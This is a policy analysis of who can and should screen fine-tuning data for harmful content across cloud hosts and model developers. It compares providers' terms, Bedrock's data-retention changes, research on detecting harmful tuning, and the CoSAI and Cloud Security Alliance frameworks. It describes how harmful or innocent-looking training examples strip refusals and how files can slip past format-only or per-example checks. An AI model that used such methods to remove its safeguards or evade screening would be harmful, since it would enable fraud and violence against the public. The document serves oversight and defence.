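Together AI's *Data preparation* describes the company's checks on uploaded files. Before uploading a file, customers can check its text encoding, structure, size and number of examples. After the upload, Together's server checks that the examples follow the right pattern, such as alternating user and assistant messages. A file that fails receives the status "INVALID_FORMAT". None of the checks on the page test for harmful content, so a well-formatted set of instructions for fraud would pass them all.

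Together also accepts files in which the customer has already converted the text into tokens, which are stored as numbers. The documented check confirms that such a file has the right fields. A tool for detecting harmful text would first have to convert the numbers back into words.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 10 January, gives the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' content, by automated or manual review. The terms define that content to include training datasets, so the clause plainly covers training data, unlike most of the clauses on abuse detection at the larger hosts.

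The customer's obligations are much firmer. Customers are responsible for all the datasets they upload, including whether these are "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose. They must not use the service to develop a model that breaks the law, and they agree to cover the company's losses from claims about their data or tuning, much as Anthropic's customers do. The company accepts "no responsibility or liability" to the customer for the creation of tuned models.

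Thinking Machines Lab also lets customers tune on datasets it supplies. Its terms make customers responsible for their own datasets but don't assign responsibility for harmful examples in the company's. The general disclaimer seems to protect the company even then, although the terms' limits on liability don't apply to gross negligence or violations of law.

Thinking Machines Lab both develops and hosts its own models on Tinker, as OpenAI does with GPT models. Like OpenAI, it can test a tuned model before release, but neither its service terms nor its model policy commits it to do so. It may also let customers download the tuned weights of certain open models, and it cannot monitor how those weights are used afterwards.

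For privacy reasons, Together forbids customers to send it any medical or financial information, and Thinking Machines Lab forbids uploads that include health or financial information. A hospital that uploaded real discharge letters to train a model would break both companies' standard terms, even if the letters posed no danger to the model's safeguards. Both companies rely on the customer to apply these rules.

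The two companies also make outside testing harder. Both prohibit customers from using the service for benchmarking or competitive analysis, and Together bans attempts to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability" of its services. A researcher who uploaded harmful files to see which ones the host rejected might breach these terms. AWS's service terms, by contrast, permit evaluations. Disputes with Thinking Machines Lab go to confidential arbitration. Its terms are also not intended to give third parties any rights, so someone harmed by a tuned model could not easily rely on the contract.

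Databricks, a data and AI company, has been retiring its tuning service. Databricks' *Foundation Model Fine-tuning (deprecated)* scheduled the service for removal on 14 August 2026, though existing jobs would continue to work. The service offered nine Llama models. Databricks made customers responsible for complying with the licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and, for Llama 3.2, with Meta's acceptable use policy. It also offered Llama 3.3 but left it out of the table of licences, so customers would have had to look elsewhere for the terms.

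Databricks gave customers a program that, according to the company, checks that their data file has the right format before training and helps estimate the cost. Databricks also warned that tuning can make a model worse at tasks missing from the training data, and advised customers to train for fewer rounds if this happens. That advice might limit accidental damage to a model's refusals, but Databricks presented it as a way to preserve performance.

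Databricks recommends that customers move to AI Runtime, where they can train models on rented processors. The pages on the retired service don't settle whether Databricks screens data there, and its wider use policies could assign that duty to someone. Like its tuning page, its guidance on third-party models makes the customer responsible for each provider's terms, including any restrictions on use. One provider, TypeSafe AI, runs its model on its own computers and supplies it through Databricks. TypeSafe AI's terms, not the customer's agreement with Databricks, cover the customer's use of that model and the data involved.

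## Who is able to screen training data

Most hosts and developers leave responsibility for the content of a training file to the customer. Other arrangements may be workable, because the host's software can also read the file. It has to process every example to train the model. A developer that isn't also the host usually can't read the file.

### The path of a Bedrock tuning job

AWS divides its cloud into accounts, each with its own storage and permissions. A Bedrock tuning job involves three of them, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a community post based on an AWS conference talk. The customer's account holds the training file. An account run by the Bedrock team coordinates the job, and the training takes place in a "model deployment account", which AWS also owns.

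The customer first gives Bedrock permission to read the training file. The sample permissions in AWS's *Model customization access and security* (April 2026 version) let Bedrock list and read files in the training bucket but write only to a separate output bucket. The customer can limit this access to one folder or to particular jobs. The training system then connects to the customer's account, reads the examples and saves the tuned model in the deployment account.

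Encryption doesn't hide the examples from this system, because AWS's software must be able to read the data while the job runs. A customer who encrypts the file with its own key must therefore let Bedrock decrypt it. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models* (September 2026 version), customers can also protect the tuned model with their own key, and can later stop Bedrock from using the model by withdrawing its access to that key.

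Bedrock doesn't keep training data after the job ends, so AWS can screen it only before or during training. If someone later traced a fraud to the tuned model, investigators would need the customer's copy of the training file. AWS warns that tuned models can repeat parts of their training data, so some of the evidence might survive in the model.

AWS also promises to use the data "only for fine tuning" a Bedrock model. A strict reading of that promise would rule out a safety check, but AWS's error message about Anthropic's terms mentions automated tests on tuning jobs, so AWS presumably counts such tests as part of the tuning service.

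Model developers can't screen the data customers use to tune their models on Amazon Bedrock. AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account that developers can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS doesn't pass them the training data either. If a customer tunes Llama on Bedrock, Meta can't open the training file, watch the job or test the result. At most, Meta might learn from AWS's usage information that a job took place.

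| Party | Training file | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning customer | Holds it | Can send prompts | Can send prompts |
| AWS, as host | Its software reads the file during the job | Holds a copy | Holds it |
| Separate model developer | No access | Holds it | No access |

When one company is both developer and host, as Amazon is for Nova, it has everything listed in the second and third rows. Research on harmful tuning often assumes this simpler arrangement. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage during training, describes a single "service provider" that tunes and runs the model, and assigns that provider "complete responsibility for ensuring safety".

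On Bedrock, the developer knows how it trained the model to refuse, while the host has the customer's file. The host could still use a defence like the one in *Surgery*, which requires two sets of harmful prompts, one with safe answers and one with harmful answers. The host can get both sets from public sources, so it would not need the developer's private training data.

### Promises about people and promises about software

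A host can promise that its staff won't read customers' data and still check it automatically. AWS describes Mantle, its newer system for running Bedrock models, as having "zero operator access", meaning that AWS staff have no technical way to reach customer data. In the November 2026 version of its abuse detection page, AWS applies the same term to all of Bedrock, with exceptions for certain models and for child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to run automated detection.

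Nova Forge models are also subject to automated checks, but SageMaker Inference doesn't store the prompts and outputs. AWS may compile and share anonymised figures from the classifiers. A host can therefore check content and keep only the results. Microsoft similarly checks training data on Azure without storing the file as part of the evaluation.

A customer can't tell from a privacy promise whether the host screens training data. A hospital might take "no human access" to mean that nothing inspects its discharge letters, when software could be scanning every line. A host that promises to keep its staff away from training data also can't cite that promise as a reason not to screen the data automatically.

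Without human reviewers, a check is limited because nobody can consider why a customer needs violent examples. If the host keeps no data, it is also harder for it to recognise a rejected file that a customer has reworded and resubmitted. The host could still count each account's failures by recording the verdicts without the examples.

### Bedrock's retention rules for frontier models

In June 2026, AWS changed a central privacy promise for safety reasons. Model developers had never seen Bedrock customers' prompts and outputs before then, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it required customers to let it share this data with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the data to be retained for 30 days and reviewed by humans, and AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

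Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company retains conversations. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that works. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when software flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter.

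Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected in a post for Securosis that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between customers and developers. Customers would now have to treat Anthropic as another company processing their data and revise their contracts and compliance records. Healthcare customers had a related problem. One commenter quoted by InfoQ had an agreement allowing AWS to handle patient data but no such agreement with Anthropic.

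Farris accepted that the setting was the customer's responsibility. He complained that AWS had released it without warning, so anyone with the right key could switch on sharing for a whole account before the security team knew the setting existed. AWS had also designed a control that let organisations forbid the change, but hadn't published it at launch. Snowflake's investors made a similar complaint about MFA.

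The two companies also seemed to disagree about where the data went. AWS wrote that the data left AWS's boundary, while Anthropic wrote that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data inside AWS's storage, but neither company had clearly answered the question in writing. Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew the models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive.

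The models later returned, and AWS revised the rule. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention* still required sharing data with the developer. By the November 2026 version, AWS was keeping prompts and outputs for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within its own boundary for up to 30 days, and AWS staff could review them on Anthropic's behalf.

In the August 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, AWS promises that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers". However, on the November page, AWS writes only that such sharing "is not supported today", which leaves room for another change. Customers who agreed to sharing in June don't have to withdraw that permission, although AWS recommends switching to the newer setting.

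Anthropic has since offered some customers another arrangement, described in its September 2026 announcement *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. These customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software looks for serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff review them. Customers must still accept monitoring, as The Stack notes. Eligible Bedrock customers may use the Fable models without any retention while they wait, until 31 December 2026, according to the November abuse detection page.

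A similar system for tuning data would help a firm that accidentally included harmful examples or whose file a third party had poisoned. It would do little to stop a customer who meant to build a harmful model, because the warning would go to that customer.

None of these retention rules covers tuning data. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (November 2026 version) applies them to prompts and completions, and no Fable model was on AWS's July list of models that customers could tune. But the rules show that a host will change its privacy terms to meet a developer's safety conditions. Under the November version, the host checks the data to satisfy a developer that never receives it. A developer could ask a host to treat training files the same way, and AWS's error message suggests that Anthropic once did.

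### How well harmful tuning can be detected

A host that can read a file may still fail to recognise it as harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI system could do better than an ordinary content filter. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data and to the model before and after tuning, and asked it to investigate.

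The auditor could read individual examples, request a summary of the whole file, send prompts to both models and write code. It could also run the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' experiment and adapt them to patterns it found in the data. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers audited 13 models tuned through OpenAI's service, eight harmful and five benign, 20 times each. The harmful cases were designed to be difficult. Every training example looked harmless on its own, so a filter that judged examples one at a time would have passed all eight files. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that the auditor flagged, at thresholds that also flagged 1% or 5% of benign-model audits.

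| What the auditor could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and prompts | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, prompts and adapted tests | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the training data made the largest difference. An auditor that could only send prompts found almost nothing, because some of the models misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way, and the clue to that way of prompting was in the training file. An outside researcher who can use a tuned model but can't see its training data is in much the same position, while the host has everything the auditor needed.

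An honest customer usually has this access too, since the auditor used the file and ordinary prompts to the two models. Egler and colleagues have released their code, so a firm with enough technical skill could audit its own job. This makes it harder to argue that only the host can do more than a basic scan.

The auditor would probably detect cruder files, such as plain instructions for fraud, more often than the detection rate suggests. The false-alarm rate is less certain because it comes from 100 audits of five benign models. A rate of 1% therefore means one false alarm, which is too little evidence to predict what would happen across thousands of customers' jobs.

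Some of the high scores for benign models were also partly justified. A model tuned on Kashmiri text, for example, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. The customer who tuned it might well want to know that, but would not want the host to treat the tuning job as an attack. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still often evade the auditor, and that it needs to improve before hosts can rely on it.

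Combining several audits reduced the false alarms. When a second auditor reviewed ten separate investigations, using only the data and prompts, it detected 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. This requires at least ten times as many audits per job, so a host would have to weigh the extra computing against the harm of wrongly stopping customers.

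*GradShield* (2026) filters training data by estimating how much harm each example would do in tuning, instead of how offensive its text is. Its scores were generally higher for harmful datasets than for benign ones. OpenAI's moderation scores, which hosts could use as a simple filter, completely failed to separate one harmful dataset from ordinary data because that dataset's examples were not openly harmful.

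Other methods examine the finished model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a component that prompts a tuned model to describe what it has learned. Across nine models with hidden harmful behaviour, between 7% and 28% of the answers revealed that behaviour. Because a single answer was unreliable, another program then combined many answers into five guesses.

*CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful tuning in a model's internal activity. In one test, the researchers mixed harmful medical advice into the training data. A comparison method based on the model's answers first detected the harm when 7.5% of the data was harmful, and even then at most four of 30 test prompts produced a harmful answer. Neither method produced a signal when the model was tuned on a harmless legal persona or on random text. That is encouraging for legitimate customers, though the test covered only one harmful subject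 and two harmless comparisons. The *CANARY* method requires access to the model's internals, which the host has but a Bedrock customer doesn't.

False alarms remain a problem in the newest work. *Localize-and-Detect*, published in October 2026, audits models for signs that someone has planted a bias in a particular task. In three runs on 48 clean models, it flagged one, two and one of them, a false-alarm rate of 2% to 4%. Three of the four alarms concerned the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer. The method couldn't tell this habit from planted content without knowing which tasks the customer had trained. A host could clear the model quickly by looking at the training file.

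Better tools won't remove every limit on data screening, because the harm may come from a combination of examples or take a form that the tool can't interpret. *Surgery* assumes that a provider can't separate harmful examples from benign ones at all. The 2025 audits don't support an assumption that strong about whole files, because they detected 23% of some very difficult cases from the training data alone. But they suggest that a host shouldn't rely only on the data check.

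### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when harmful jobs are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose customers submit 10,000 tuning jobs, of which 10 are harmful. A check catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990, or about 200 jobs. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} \approx \frac{9}{209} \approx 4\%$$

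About 96% of the flagged customers have therefore done nothing wrong. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Harmful jobs flagged | Legitimate jobs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Ten times as many harmful jobs | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Rates from Egler and colleagues' full auditor | About 6 | 100 | 5% |

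The AWS and Microsoft documentation on tuning doesn't include the number of harmful jobs the companies receive or the false-alarm rate of their checks, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality.

If each review took an hour and cost $100, reviewing the 209 flags would cost $20,900, or about $2,300 for every harmful job caught and about $2 for every job submitted. Most commercial customers could afford $2 per job. On the smallest jobs, however, it would exceed the price of the training, since Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 to remove a model's refusals.

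A host can avoid this expense by rejecting every flagged job automatically, but then the 200 legitimate customers have to work out what is wrong with files that may have nothing wrong with them. A firm that trains content filters may fail the check repeatedly, while other customers never notice it.

Human review would spare many of these firms, but reviewers would have to open 200 innocent customers' files to find nine harmful ones. Some files would contain medical letters or trade secrets, and a host that had promised that its staff wouldn't look at training data would have to change that promise or ask each customer for permission. Honest customers might agree in order to get their jobs approved, but a refusal wouldn't prove bad intent, because some firms can't legally let outsiders read their data.

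A second automatic check could reduce the number of files people have to read. Suppose the host sent all 209 flagged jobs to an auditor that performed at the rates Egler and colleagues measured. The auditor would flag about five of the nine harmful jobs and two of the 200 legitimate ones, so most of the remaining flags would be correct. But the host would miss five of the original 10 harmful jobs instead of one. The real result would probably be worse, because the second check may well make the same mistakes on legitimate files as the first.

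## Industry frameworks that try to name one accountable party

A host's check can miss a harmful file or block an honest customer, and hosts' documents rarely specify who answers for these mistakes. In May and June 2026, two industry groups published frameworks that divide duties among all the companies behind an AI system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) calls for exactly one accountable party for each activity, but its charts and definitions can make different parties accountable for the same tuning job. The Cloud Security Alliance asks platform operators to check tuning data, though mainly for errors and tampering.

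### The difference between accountable and responsible

Organisations often divide work with a RACI chart, a table showing which people or teams are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for the result. In a hospital that tunes a model, an analyst might be responsible for removing abusive messages from the training file, while the head of the data team is accountable for whether the file is fit to use.

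Several people can share the work, but a responsibility chart normally allows only one accountable party per task. If two managers both answer for the training file, each may assume that the other has checked it.

This arrangement works best inside one organisation, where the head of the data team can tell the analyst to redo the work and has a superior who will ask what went wrong. Separate companies have no chain of command between them, so an accountable company can correct a responsible one only if a contract, a licence or the law gives it that power. In Bovens's terms, a chart that spans several companies names the actor but not the forum that can question it.

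### CoSAI's chart for tuning

CoSAI's governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider (CoSAI's term for the model developer). Microsoft uses three layers. The contributors and reviewers of CoSAI's framework include employees of Meta, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, although CoSAI notes that the document doesn't necessarily represent the views of every member.

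CoSAI wants to stop suppliers from blaming one another. In its main example, an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform answers for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer answers for the chatbot's guardrails, and the company that deployed it for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Investigators can then ask which layer's controls failed.

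The table below shows four activities from CoSAI's charts. It leaves out suppliers of software for AI agents, which have a supporting role in all four.

| Activity | Model provider | Cloud platform | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Model fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
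| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |
| AI computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |

Each row has one accountable party, as CoSAI intends. But CoSAI doesn't define any of the labels, and it blurs the main distinction, between being accountable and being responsible, when it calls this an "accountability framework" that answers "who is responsible for each component". The meaning of "support" matters most for tuning. "Support" could mean that a host has to screen every training file, screen files when a customer asks, or only supply the computers.

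### A test case: Llama on Bedrock

For example, an insurer might tune one of Meta's Llama models on Bedrock to help its staff summarise claims. If Meta is the model provider, the chart makes Meta accountable for the tuning, the insurer responsible as application developer, and AWS a supporter. But Meta would then have to answer for work it couldn't see, because it has no access to the training file, the tuning job or the tuned model. Meta hasn't agreed to do so in its Llama licences.

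Part of this assignment makes sense. Meta decided how much safety training Llama received, and Ham and colleagues found that this affects how well its refusals survive tuning. By analogy with the chatbot example, Meta could reasonably answer for how easily tuning weakens those refusals and for warning customers about it. This duty is much narrower than answering for every file a customer uploads.

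The insurer might instead count as the model provider, because CoSAI defines model providers as actors that "develop, train, evaluate, and tune" models. The role also includes those who "significantly modify existing models for distribution". The insurer doesn't distribute its model, so it doesn't fit that second description, but the wording doesn't clearly limit the role to companies that distribute models.

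CoSAI's definition of an application developer leaves it unclear whether someone who tunes a model is included. It allows for "light customization", but the examples are writing better prompts and having the model look up documents. Unlike tuning, neither changes the model's weights.

If the insurer is the model provider, it is both accountable and responsible. It has the training file and can test the tuned model, so it is at least able to answer for the result. CoSAI's table for managed AI platforms, which gives Bedrock as an example, similarly assigns "training data management" and "fine-tuning decisions" to customers, while the host provides the models, the computers and "basic guardrails".

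This table may be consistent with the chart, because the table divides responsibilities without specifying who is accountable. Meta could still answer for work that the insurer does. But someone who read only the table would probably conclude that the insurer answers for its training data, while a reader of the chart alone might conclude that Meta does.

Distribution is also a poor test of who is accountable for harmful tuning. A company that sold its tuned model to other insurers would clearly be a model provider. A fraudster who tuned Llama to write scam messages might never distribute the model, because the scam only requires sending the messages. If CoSAI's definition covers only companies that distribute models, Meta would be accountable for the fraudster's tuning job.

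AWS has only a supporting role in tuning, whether Meta or the insurer is accountable for it. CoSAI gives cloud platforms other duties, such as securing the infrastructure, keeping it available, and providing encryption and access controls. Whoever runs a finished model must also monitor its outputs, but CoSAI separates this work from tuning. As a result, AWS has no clear duty to run a check that customers can't switch off, even though it is the company best able to do so.

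The chart is easier to apply when the developer is also the host. If the insurer tuned Amazon's Nova, Amazon would be accountable as model provider, and its software would read the training file. The result is also fairly clear when a customer runs an open-weight model on SageMaker. CoSAI treats this as rented infrastructure and gives the customer "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior".

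CoSAI already breaks systems into components, and it could likewise divide tuning on Bedrock into several activities. The insurer could be accountable for choosing the examples, AWS for screening them, and Meta for documenting how tuning affects Llama's refusals. Each company would then answer for something it can see and control. Someone would also need to be accountable for testing the tuned model, which either AWS or the insurer could do.

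CoSAI expects organisations to adapt the framework in this way. Its plan allows two weeks to customise the framework and negotiate with vendors, then a month to set up a governance committee and add the charts to vendors' contracts. A large bank might persuade AWS to accept extra duties, but a small firm on standard terms probably couldn't.

### The limits of CoSAI's framework

CoSAI claims that its framework, unlike existing three-layer models, addresses the governance of training data. It cites the September 2024 version of one of those models, Microsoft's. By June 2026, Microsoft's page at least listed training data as an asset to protect, so the claim is now too strong.

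CoSAI's remedy mostly concerns the data used to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that customers later tune. In its section on training data, CoSAI asks companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to verify their data sources and licences, test for bias, protect privacy, and record where the data came from. These duties cover the data Meta used to build Llama, but they don't clearly cover the file that an insurer uploads years later to tune it.

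CoSAI also notes that AWS had not published an AI shared responsibility model. An Amazon employee reviewed the document, so this is unlikely to be an oversight. AWS has its Scoping Matrix and its page on the responsible use of Nova, but neither assigns tasks to each party as CoSAI's charts do.

Harmful tuning data may be partly outside CoSAI's remit. CoSAI focuses on protecting AI systems from unauthorised access, tampering and misuse, and excludes content safety, including "hateful or abusive content, malware, or phishing generation". If a stranger altered the insurer's training file, CoSAI would treat it as a security problem. If a customer deliberately trained a model to write phishing messages, that might count as misuse, but the most obvious harm, phishing, is on CoSAI's list of exclusions.

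The framework calls for evidence that each party has done its job, which could help outsiders check. For a cloud platform, the minimum evidence is an independent audit report on its security controls, a summary of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and commitments on handling incidents. None of these would necessarily show whether the platform screens training data.

CoSAI's framework doesn't define what happens when an accountable party fails to meet its responsibilities. It leaves penalties and compensation to regulation, contracts and organisations' own policies, and advises companies to cover them in their agreements with vendors. So even if everyone agreed that Meta was accountable for the insurer's tuning, the framework alone wouldn't require Meta to pay or fix anything.

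CoSAI presents its work as a complement to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CoSAI says that NIST defines what organisations should achieve and CoSAI defines who should do it. If so, a company could follow NIST's framework closely and still have to decide whether the host or the customer should screen a training file.

### The AI Controls Matrix

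The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of measures, or controls, that organisations should have in place. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, which the Alliance says come with "clear ownership models". According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, an organisation first identifies the AI systems it needs to protect, then selects the controls that fit its role, puts them in place and checks its compliance with a questionnaire.

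The matrix has five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, "orchestrated service provider", application provider and AI customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) defines the orchestrated service provider as the company that supplies an AI platform, which describes AWS when it runs Bedrock. AWS also fits the definition of a cloud service provider in the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), because it supplies the underlying infrastructure.

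The insurer's role is again uncertain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) define a model provider as one that "develops, trains, and distributes" foundation or tuned models. The insurer doesn't distribute its model, so it is more likely an AI customer, or an application provider if it builds the tool its staff use.

The table summarises the guidelines for model providers and platform operators under the most relevant controls. DSP controls concern data, and MDS controls concern model security.

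| Control | Model provider | Platform operator |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (DSP-21) | The general measures for every role | The general measures, plus checks for anomalies before data enters the AI system |
| Data integrity (DSP-23) | Look for outliers and possible poisoning during training | Check format, labels, duplicates and drift before training or tuning |
| Training pipeline security (MDS-01) | Review code, restrict access and carry out audits | Not applicable |
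| Scanning of finished models (MDS-02) | Scan after training or tuning | Not applicable |
| Hardening against attacks (MDS-07) | Test the model against known attacks and strengthen it | Not applicable |

The two data controls give platform operators more to do than CoSAI's "support" does. Under DSP-23, an operator should check a tuning file before the job starts, and under DSP-21 it should look for suspicious changes in the data. All roles share a longer list of measures against poisoning, including vetting data sources, recording who changed a file and setting alert thresholds.

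Neither control has a single owner. The model provider, the platform operator and the customer all have duties under both, so each could assume that another had caught a problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* partly address this through another control, under which organisations should record governance roles in a RACI chart that includes external partners. The insurer and AWS could use such a chart to agree who screens the data. Organisations should share the chart with everyone involved, but the control doesn't require them to publish it.

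Customers' specific duties under DSP-21 are to review the model's outputs, watch for illogical ones and report unusual behaviour to the model provider. If the insurer reported a problem to Meta, Meta could look for a weakness in Llama that might affect other customers, but it couldn't trace the problem to particular training examples.

The model security controls fit Bedrock less well. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines assign model hardening to model providers and exempt platform operators because the work requires "access to model artifacts and weights". On Bedrock, AWS, the platform operator, has this access to the tuned model, while Meta, the model provider, doesn't.

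Scanning has a similar problem. The Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to scan a model after tuning, to check that neither the training data nor the training environment "introduced attacks". The shared guidance for this control applies to model providers and application providers. Neither Meta nor the insurer can examine the tuned model's internals. AWS could, but it is exempt as a platform operator.

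These problems come from treating each role as if it always had the same access. The exemptions suit a platform operator that only passes prompts to someone else's model and may never hold the weights. AWS might take on some of the missing duties in its other role as a cloud service provider, but the guidance that model providers and cloud service providers share for the training pipeline covers only protecting passwords and other credentials, and logging activity.

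### Tampering by outsiders and harmful data from customers

Most measures in the data controls protect a file that its owner wants to keep clean. Suppose someone tried to break into the insurer's storage and add examples that would teach the model to approve false claims. Access controls could keep the intruder out. If they failed, a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) would show that the file had changed, and the logs might show which account had changed it.

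The controls could also catch some accidents. If a few abusive messages were mixed in with thousands of ordinary claims, a search for outliers might flag them. It would be less likely to flag everyday datasets such as Alpaca or Dolly, which can also weaken a model's refusals.

These measures are less effective against a customer who wants a harmful model. A file containing only scam messages can be correctly formatted and consistently labelled, and it has no outliers because every example is harmful. If it is the customer's first file, the host has no earlier version to compare it with. Its checksum will also match, because nobody has tampered with it.

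Another data control, DSP-24, concerns whether training data is relevant to the model's intended use. The guidelines for customers give the example of a fraud detection model for shops, which should not be trained on healthcare data. A relevance check would not exclude scam messages from the training data of a model intended to commit fraud, because they are relevant to that use.

DSP-21 also recommends sending alerts to the owner of the data, who in this case is the fraudster. The guidelines don't tell the platform operator to reject the file or report the customer.

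Some passages are broader. DSP-21 calls for measures to "prevent data poisoning" without limiting it to outsiders, and DSP-23 calls for regular reviews to detect "misuse of AI datasets". A host could reasonably cite either to justify screening for harmful content. A separate control on acceptable use requires every organisation to write rules covering its training sets, and those rules could help the insurer discipline an employee who tuned a model to produce scam messages.

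But the controls on poisoning and integrity don't list kinds of harmful content to look for, whereas Microsoft does for its check on Azure. A host could follow those controls' specific measures without testing whether the training examples teach a model to help with dangerous requests.

### Published assessments

Both frameworks are voluntary. CoSAI labels its document a "non-standards track" product, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a page about the earlier version, offers the matrix as a free download that organisations can choose to use. A company may still feel pressure to adopt one, since a bank or hospital could refuse to buy from a host that hasn't. A contract could also make a voluntary duty binding.

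The Cloud Security Alliance gives outsiders more to check than CoSAI does. Its STAR Registry is a public list of cloud services and the assessments their providers have submitted. In October 2025 it launched a version for AI with two levels (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At the first level, a company assesses itself with a questionnaire based on the matrix. The second level is a certification. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several ways to obtain it, including one that builds on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

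At least one host, Microsoft, has a Level 2 certification for Microsoft 365, its office software, and has published its answers to the AI questionnaire. This gives customers and researchers specific statements to challenge. But Microsoft 365 is a separate product from Foundry, where customers tune models, so the certification doesn't show how well Microsoft screens training data.

OpenAI's entry covers a more relevant product but uses an older questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) includes the platform through which customers tune OpenAI's models. It is a Level 1 entry based on the general questionnaire for cloud services. OpenAI last updated it on 24 June 2025, about two weeks before the first version of the AI Controls Matrix came out.

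## Does the division leave no one accountable?

Suppose a customer sends 1,000 training examples to a tuning service. In 900, a chatbot answers ordinary emails about orders and refunds. In the other 100, it complies with requests it should refuse, such as writing a phishing message or planning an assault. When Yi and colleagues tuned a small Google model on a file with the same proportion of harmful examples, it gave unsafe answers to about half of their harmful prompts. The customer could be a fraudster, a firm that copied old messages without reading them, or a firm whose file a stranger altered.

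### One file on four routes

The table covers this file on four hosts. On Bedrock, the model is Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the only closed model from an outside developer on AWS's July 2026 list of tunable models. AWS has since retired it in the one region where customers could tune it, so that row describes the summer of 2026. The other models are OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure, a Gemini model on Google's cloud, and Meta's Llama on Together AI.

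| Route | Check on the training data | Check on the finished model | Check on use | Stated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock | AWS has an error message that "automated tests flagged this fine-tuning job", but doesn't promise to run the tests | None in the AWS documents discussed so far | AWS "may use" automated abuse detection | The job fails, or AWS "may suspend" the customer. None for AWS or Anthropic. |
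| GPT-4o on Azure | Microsoft: "your data is evaluated" for four kinds of harm | Microsoft: "the resulting model is evaluated" for the same four | Microsoft monitors prompts and outputs for abuse | The job fails or Microsoft refuses deployment, without charge. None for Microsoft or OpenAI. |
| Gemini on Google's cloud | None on Google's pages about shared responsibility, responsible AI and abuse monitoring | None on those pages, though Google advises customers to test their own applications | Google "uses automated safety classifiers" | Google may suspend the customer. None for Google. |
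| Llama on Together AI | Format checks only | None in Together's terms or data guide | Together "may monitor" use | A badly formatted file fails, and Together may suspend the customer. None for Together or Meta. |

Only Microsoft has said in advance that it will check the content of this file. Its check should stop the job if the descriptions of assaults are severe enough, because violence is one of its four categories. If all 100 examples were phishing messages, the file might pass, since none of the categories covers fraud. Microsoft's test of the finished model could still detect the harm, because Qi and colleagues found that models trained on a few harmful examples also complied with harmful requests they hadn't seen. A model trained on phishing might therefore fail a test about violence.

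An attacker could also make the examples look innocent. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no openly toxic content that taught the model to put obedience to the user first. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 complied with almost any harmful instruction. If the 100 examples were like these, Microsoft's data check would have little to detect, and the outcome would depend on its test of the finished model.

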